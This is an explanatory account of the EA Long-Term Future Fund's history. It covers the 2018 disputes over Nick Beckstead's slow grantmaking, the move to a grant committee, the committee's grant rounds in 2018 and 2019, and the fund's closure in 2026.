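Gaensbauer's main charge was that Beckstead was not running the fund the way CEA had described it to donors. On the fund's page, CEA had said that people who preferred established organisations might not want to donate, because Beckstead had a record of funding newer ones and "this trend is likely to continue" if he kept finding promising opportunities. In April, Beckstead had said he would mostly fund established organisations instead. Gaensbauer thought many of the donors would otherwise have given to new projects, and that these projects were now losing money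 to a fund that would not consider them.

He asked for a new public plan and more managers, and he wanted donors to tell CEA which kinds of projects they hoped to support. He urged people to stop giving to both of Beckstead's funds until at least one of these things happened.

Gaensbauer was wrong to write that the money would sit unspent for almost two years because Beckstead might not make grants until 2019. Beckstead had promised to spend all of it by July 2018, and 2019 was the date of the following round.

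Beckstead replied that in 2017 he had not decided how to divide the money between new and established organisations. He had since come to favour established ones, because EA Grants had started to fund small projects and he had found fewer new organisations to support than he expected. Open Phil was giving established organisations more than he had expected, which was a reason not to fund them, but on balance he still preferred them.

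Beckstead thought the fund's page, read as a whole, should have told donors that they were giving him money to distribute at his discretion, and he did not think it promised a focus on new organisations. He had meant the disputed sentence as a warning about the risks of funding new organisations. But he regretted that it said "likely" instead of "may", which he called an error he had failed to catch. He also pointed out that the first grant from each of his two funds had gone to a new organisation (BERI and Effective Altruism Sweden).

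Gaensbauer had understood what CEA wanted, although Beckstead was right that a sentence in a list of reasons not to donate is not a promise. In *Mistakes we've made*, CEA says that funding small new projects was "originally one of the functions we hoped EA Funds would provide". The old wording was still on the page three months after Beckstead's update, so a new donor could easily have read it and missed the change of plan.

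Gaensbauer accepted the explanation. He told Beckstead that it "more than exonerate[d]" him of any suspicion of bad faith, and apologised for accusations that other people had made in the comments. He now blamed CEA for failing to keep donors informed. He still thought the fund should support new projects and needed managers with time to find them.

### What donors thought

One donor had given to the Long-Term Future Fund every month for more than a year to avoid investigating charities. After reading Gaensbauer's post, the donor cancelled the payments and considered investing the money until better opportunities appeared. Another commenter trusted Beckstead's good faith but understood why people would stop giving when they heard from him so rarely. Gaensbauer advised the donor not to judge other effective altruist organisations by this case, which he considered unusual.

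Another donor, who had once worked at CEA, was still enthusiastic. This donor trusted Beckstead's judgment, partly because finding good organisations was his full-time job and he could test his views on well-informed colleagues, and was grateful to leave the decision to him.

In the 2017 survey by 80,000 Hours, leaders in the movement also gave the Long-Term Future Fund about half of the votes for the most cost-effective of the four funds. The fund had made only the BERI grant by then, so the result reflected confidence in the cause, and perhaps in Beckstead, more than anything the fund had achieved. The donor who stayed gave reasons that would have been just as good before the fund made any grants, while the donor who cancelled was reacting to how it had been run.

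### CEA's admission

CEA also contributed to the delays. In the August update, it said that early in 2018 it had decided to give EA Funds lower priority because the platform had been running stably for almost a year and other projects needed staff. The work it cut back included technical improvements and regular contact with the fund managers, so it had less contact with Beckstead while his funds were growing and donors were asking what had happened to their money.

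At a staff retreat in mid-June, CEA decided to return to EA Funds later in the year. It said it was already working on the problems when Gaensbauer published his post, and it regretted not having told donors this. It had wanted to wait until it had solved the problems and had good news to announce, but in the meantime people had begun to doubt that it was running the platform well. By then CEA and Beckstead had also agreed that he would step down.

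In the same update, CEA described the platform as largely "very successful" because it had passed on, or was about to pass on, more than $5 million to around 50 organisations. That total included donations to charities that donors had chosen themselves, so it was weak evidence that the managed funds were working well. CEA later acknowledged that in the project's first 18 months it had lowered its standard for success after the fact and played down criticism.

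CEA later explained that grants were slow because each fund had only one manager and Beckstead was running two. Bollard also ran the Animal Welfare Fund alone while working at Open Phil, yet he paid out about $750,000 in March and April 2018. Having one manager made delays more likely, but Beckstead's decision to put his Open Phil work first and CEA's failure to press him also contributed.

CEA also changed the website to show each fund's balance at the end of the previous month. These figures came directly from CEA's accounts and excluded money it had not yet received. CEA also planned to remind managers of their balances every quarter. The new figures were still sometimes wrong, because CEA published grant reports before entering the payments in its accounts.

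## Handing the fund to a committee in 2018

While drafting his April 2018 update, Beckstead told CEA that he was interested in giving up both of his funds. The update still described plans for a round of grants in 2019. CEA started looking for successors in late May, and Beckstead recommended his last grants in July. CEA announced his departure in August and named the new managers on 27 October.

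On 23 July, Beckstead replied to Gaensbauer's complaints in a comment on *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be preferable. He wrote that this was "under consideration" and that progress would depend on finding someone suitable and on CEA's other priorities. The search had begun about two months earlier, but his comment did not mention it or his wish to leave. On 4 August, Gaensbauer was still urging CEA to appoint more managers.

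People who gave during those months did not know that Beckstead was about to leave. Those who gave before the July round lost little, since he spent everything the fund held. But those who gave after it because they trusted Beckstead were leaving the decisions to successors whom CEA had not yet chosen.

### Why Beckstead left

In his resignation statement, which CEA published in August, Beckstead wrote that he had been appointed on the premise that he would make grants he wanted to make but could not fund through Open Phil, and that this would take little extra time. He found fewer such grants than he had expected, partly because Open Phil's budget for these areas grew faster than he had anticipated. He could have spent more time looking for other opportunities, but he thought that time was better spent at Open Phil.

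Grants that a large foundation can't make are often small or go to unfamiliar people, so they take time to find and check. A manager with no extra time is poorly placed to do this, because he mostly sees what reaches him through his main job, and Open Phil could fund most of that.

Beckstead also thought the fund needed him less because EA Grants and BERI, which had smaller budgets and more time for the work, were becoming involved. In 2018 he was sending small applicants to EA Grants. His expectation did not hold for EA Grants, which stopped considering new grants in April 2020 and, according to CEA, referred its applicants to EA Funds.

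Beckstead recommended successors who had no other way to make most of their grants and who had good reason to give the fund more attention. He thought this would also bring in different perspectives and let other people build a record as grantmakers. The first condition was probably more important than the number of managers, because five people who could already get a large employer to fund most of their ideas would have had as little use for the fund as he did.

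CEA had first believed that the funds would "significantly improve the effectiveness of the average EA donation", but it had since conceded that well-informed donors might do better on their own and was rewriting the website to reflect this. It had also become more worried that choosing managers only from Open Phil and GiveWell narrowed the range of views behind funding decisions.

CEA wanted new managers who were widely respected in the movement, had funded relevant organisations on a moderate scale, and had time to make grants about twice a year or more. It also planned a second tier of funds, provisionally called "Junior Funds", for less experienced grantmakers with useful personal networks or unusual views. CEA would probably choose them through a public contest and close any fund that did not attract enough donations in its first year. This second tier was a version of the market of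 competing managers that CEA had hoped for in 2017.

### The new team

Matt Fallshaw, a co-founder of the company Bellroy, became chair of the Long-Term Future Fund. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, joined by Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation. A separate team took over the EA Community Fund and renamed it the EA Meta Fund, which Beckstead also advised. Open Phil officers now led only one of the four funds, Bollard's, so CEA had finally kept its 2017 promise to have them lead no more than half of the funds.

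In its October announcement, CEA gave four arguments for teams:

- Several people could put more total effort into finding, checking and choosing grants, which should improve both their quality and their range.
- They would have more time to publish detailed explanations.
- They would bring different perspectives and know more potential applicants between them.
- More people would gain experience of grantmaking.

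The first two arguments directly addressed the complaints about Beckstead's management, but they depended on how much time each member had. The third depended on whom CEA picked. Fallshaw, the new chair, divided his time between his home in Melbourne and MIRI in Berkeley, and had helped organisations including CEA, CFAR and MIRI to grow. All three had received money in Beckstead's last round. Fallshaw was independent of Open Phil, but not of the small group of organisations that it and Beckstead had supported.

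CEA thought the greatest risk was probably that a team would fail to agree or would work badly together. Each team therefore chose its own formal method for making decisions, and CEA planned to compare the methods after the June 2019 round. The Long-Term Future Fund's team was considering approval voting, in which each member marks every proposal they find acceptable and the proposals with the most marks win. This avoids deadlock, but it can favour grants that nobody minds over grants that one member thinks are excellent.

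Three of the funds would now make grants in November, February and June. Hassenfeld's Global Development Fund would follow GiveWell's schedule of December, March and July, and he would keep managing it alone. CEA called his fund "something of a control group" for the team experiment, and Hassenfeld would consider forming a team in mid-2019 if the others did well.

Hassenfeld's fund was of limited use as a control because it worked on a different problem and could draw on GiveWell's research. Its results might have been better or worse for reasons unrelated to the number of managers. All four funds did move to fixed schedules at once, so a difference between them would not simply reflect how often they made grants.

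Bollard, who had distributed his fund's money more promptly than Beckstead, kept the Animal Welfare Fund but took on three colleagues. He wanted a wider range of views, because Open Phil was already dominant in the field, and more time to find unusual grants and check how past ones had turned out.

A commenter on the announcement welcomed the changes but wanted CEA to recognise officially that the community had foreseen many of the problems long before. CEA replied that feedback from donors and the community had inspired the changes "to a large degree".

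### The committee's first round

The new team made its first grants on 30 November 2018, about a month after CEA named its members. It gave away $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 available, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018), which gives the number of grantees as four but lists five.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $40,000 | Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend |
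| Jan Kulveit | $21,000 | A second summer school on AI safety |
| Ozzie Gooen | $20,000 | An online community for forecasting questions useful to the movement |
| Ought | $10,000 | A non-profit trying out alignment ideas in real applications |
| Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco | About $4,500 | An informal AI safety meeting at a machine learning conference |

A little under half the money went to new or smaller projects, none of which Beckstead had funded in 2018. MIRI again received the largest grant. The committee's published reasons were that MIRI's research was one promising approach and that MIRI expected to use more money productively. The committee did not mention the chair's connection to MIRI in this explanation, which was no more detailed than Beckstead's.

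The team kept the grant to Ought small because it thought Ought was shorter of suitable recruits than of money. The grant was partly meant to show future applicants what kind of organisation the fund liked. In the summer, Beckstead had given all the fund's money to organisations in a similar position.

More than 50 smaller projects applied, despite a very short application period. The team would have been interested in giving them about $250,000 in total, which was more than it had expected and more than twice what the fund held. The team still left about $24,500 unspent because it ran out of time to check promising applications before the end-of-year giving season.

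These numbers show that people would propose small projects if the fund invited them, and that informed grantmakers found a good share of those projects worth considering. Beckstead had not held an open round, so the fact that he found few new organisations he wanted to support was weak evidence that few existed. But the $250,000 was an estimate based on hurried reading, before anyone had done the work. Beckstead might have been more selective, and some applicants might have found money elsewhere. The team's shortage of time also supports his claim that small projects take a lot of time to vet.

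The team then estimated how much it could usefully spend in a year. It assumed a similar set of applications every three months and arrived at about $800,000 for smaller projects, slightly less than four times $250,000. If these received 40% of the money and established organisations 60%, the fund could distribute $2 million a year. This estimate relies on applications continuing at the same rate, but EA Grants had been closed to the public for much of 2018, so the first round may have drawn on a backlog.

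Even a rough figure was useful to donors. A commenter on CEA's August update had pointed out that a fund's balance means little unless managers say how much they can spend well. A balance of $1 million might mean that a fund has too much money, or that it is about to run out. Beckstead had never published an estimate of how much the fund could spend well.

### The round of April 2019

The second round was almost as large as Beckstead's last one. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reports a total of $875,150 for 21 grantees. Applications had been open for about a month when the fund unexpectedly received a gift of about $715,000, so the team reopened them for another two weeks. If the fund spent the whole gift in that round, other donations covered only about $160,000 of the grants. The fund's recovery in size is therefore weak evidence that ordinary donors had regained confidence in it.

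| | Beckstead, August 2018 | Committee, November 2018 | Committee, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $917,002 | $95,500 | $875,150 |
| Recipients | 4 | 5 | 21 |
| Share to established organisations | 100% | 52% | 29% |
| Largest grant | $488,994 (MIRI) | $40,000 (MIRI) | $150,000 (CFAR) |
| Smallest grant | $91,450 | About $4,500 | $10,000 |

The established organisations funded in April 2019 were CFAR, MIRI and Ought, which could spend their grants on anything. The other 18 grants averaged about $35,000 and went to named people for particular projects. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and Tessa Alexanian received $26,250 for a one-day meeting on biological risks. Some grants supported existing projects, such as the $70,000 Anthony Aguirre received to expand Metaculus, a forecasting platform.

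These 18 grants totaled $625,150, two and a half times what the team had considered fundable in November. That suggests the first estimate was not too optimistic, although the team may also have lowered its standards because it had an extra $715,000 to spend.

The team combined independent voting with discussion. Usually the member most enthusiastic about a grant explained it, and the explanations varied greatly in length. Habryka's included his doubts as well as his reasons. One covered a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student, to study how to limit an AI system's unintended effects on its surroundings. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to solve the central problems, but he admired how Turner had taught himself the subject and sought criticism early. He would probably not have recommended the grant without the support of other researchers. Donors could disagree with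 reasoning like this, which had hardly been possible with Beckstead's short comments.

Habryka was least confident about a $10,000 grant for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety before starting a doctorate. He did not know Lummis well and had not had time to look closely at the positive reviews. He accepted less checking partly because the grant was small and unlikely to do much harm. The committee funded such projects, which Beckstead had turned away, partly by vetting them more and partly by accepting more risk.

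Personal connections still mattered a great deal. Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers, partly because Zhu had learned a lot about AI safety from talking with each of them. One of the three, Anand Srinivasan, had co-founded a software company with Zhu, which Zhu disclosed. MIRI researchers were to assess the work of all three. The committee knew more people than Beckstead did, but applicants whom no member knew could still be at a disadvantage.

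### Grants that CEA did not make

CEA did not pay two of the grants the team recommended. One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, who wanted to prevent burnout among people working on effective altruism and existential risk. Her request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. When the team recommended a revised version in the next round, CEA decided it was outside the fund's historical scope. The other grant was $28,000 to give copies of a fan-fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, to winners of mathematics olympiads. Private donors paid for both projects, and they funded the books before CEA had made a decision.

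CEA checked grants lightly in Beckstead's time, but its approval became important once managers began recommending unusual projects by individuals. CEA later listed its handling of the 2019 recommendations among its mistakes, because the team published them before CEA had finished its checks. Disagreements over the fund's scope also delayed other grants. CEA then began completing its checks before publication.

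CEA also admitted that until the end of 2019 it had been inconsistent about how risky the funds were, and some donors were surprised or unhappy when they saw the grants. It added a risk profile to each fund. Donors had complained in 2018 that Beckstead's choices were too predictable, but some found the committee's too unpredictable.

Fallshaw left the team in July 2019, less than nine months after his appointment, and Wage became chair, as CEA announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*.

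### Later assessments

CEA later described the trouble at EA Funds as part of a wider pattern. It had run too many projects for its size, with only 20 staff at the start of 2019, and had gone through five leaders between 2016 and 2019 without enough guidance from its board, on which Beckstead sat. CEA recognised that by taking on work such as funding good projects, and doing it slowly, it may have discouraged others who would have done it better. Calculations of lost interest do not include this possible harm, because it depends on funders who never started.

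Two years later, Sempere (2021), an outside researcher, searched public information for what the committee's grantees had done, without consulting many other people, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. The grants suited this approach because each paid for a clearly defined project. Doing the same for Beckstead's 2018 round would be much harder, because nobody can tell from public information what CFAR did with an extra $174,021 of general support, let alone whether better childcare made its staff more productive.

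By August 2026 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). Beckstead's five grants account for less than 3% of that sum.

### The fund in 2026

EA Funds separated from CEA in 2020 and rejoined it on 1 July 2025. EA Funds had two full-time employees when the merger was announced, and relied mostly on part-time grantmakers (calebp, Robinson and Howie, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, 2025). By early 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund was in "maintenance mode" while CEA looked for a full-time chair, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). In August the fund's managers decided to step back and close it, partly because they had other work and partly because CEA's legal and reputational concerns limited the grants they could make. They kept control of about $2.8 million of the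 remaining money and gave about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund, as they explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The new fund belongs to CEA and has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The old managers planned to distribute their share in a final round in late 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).
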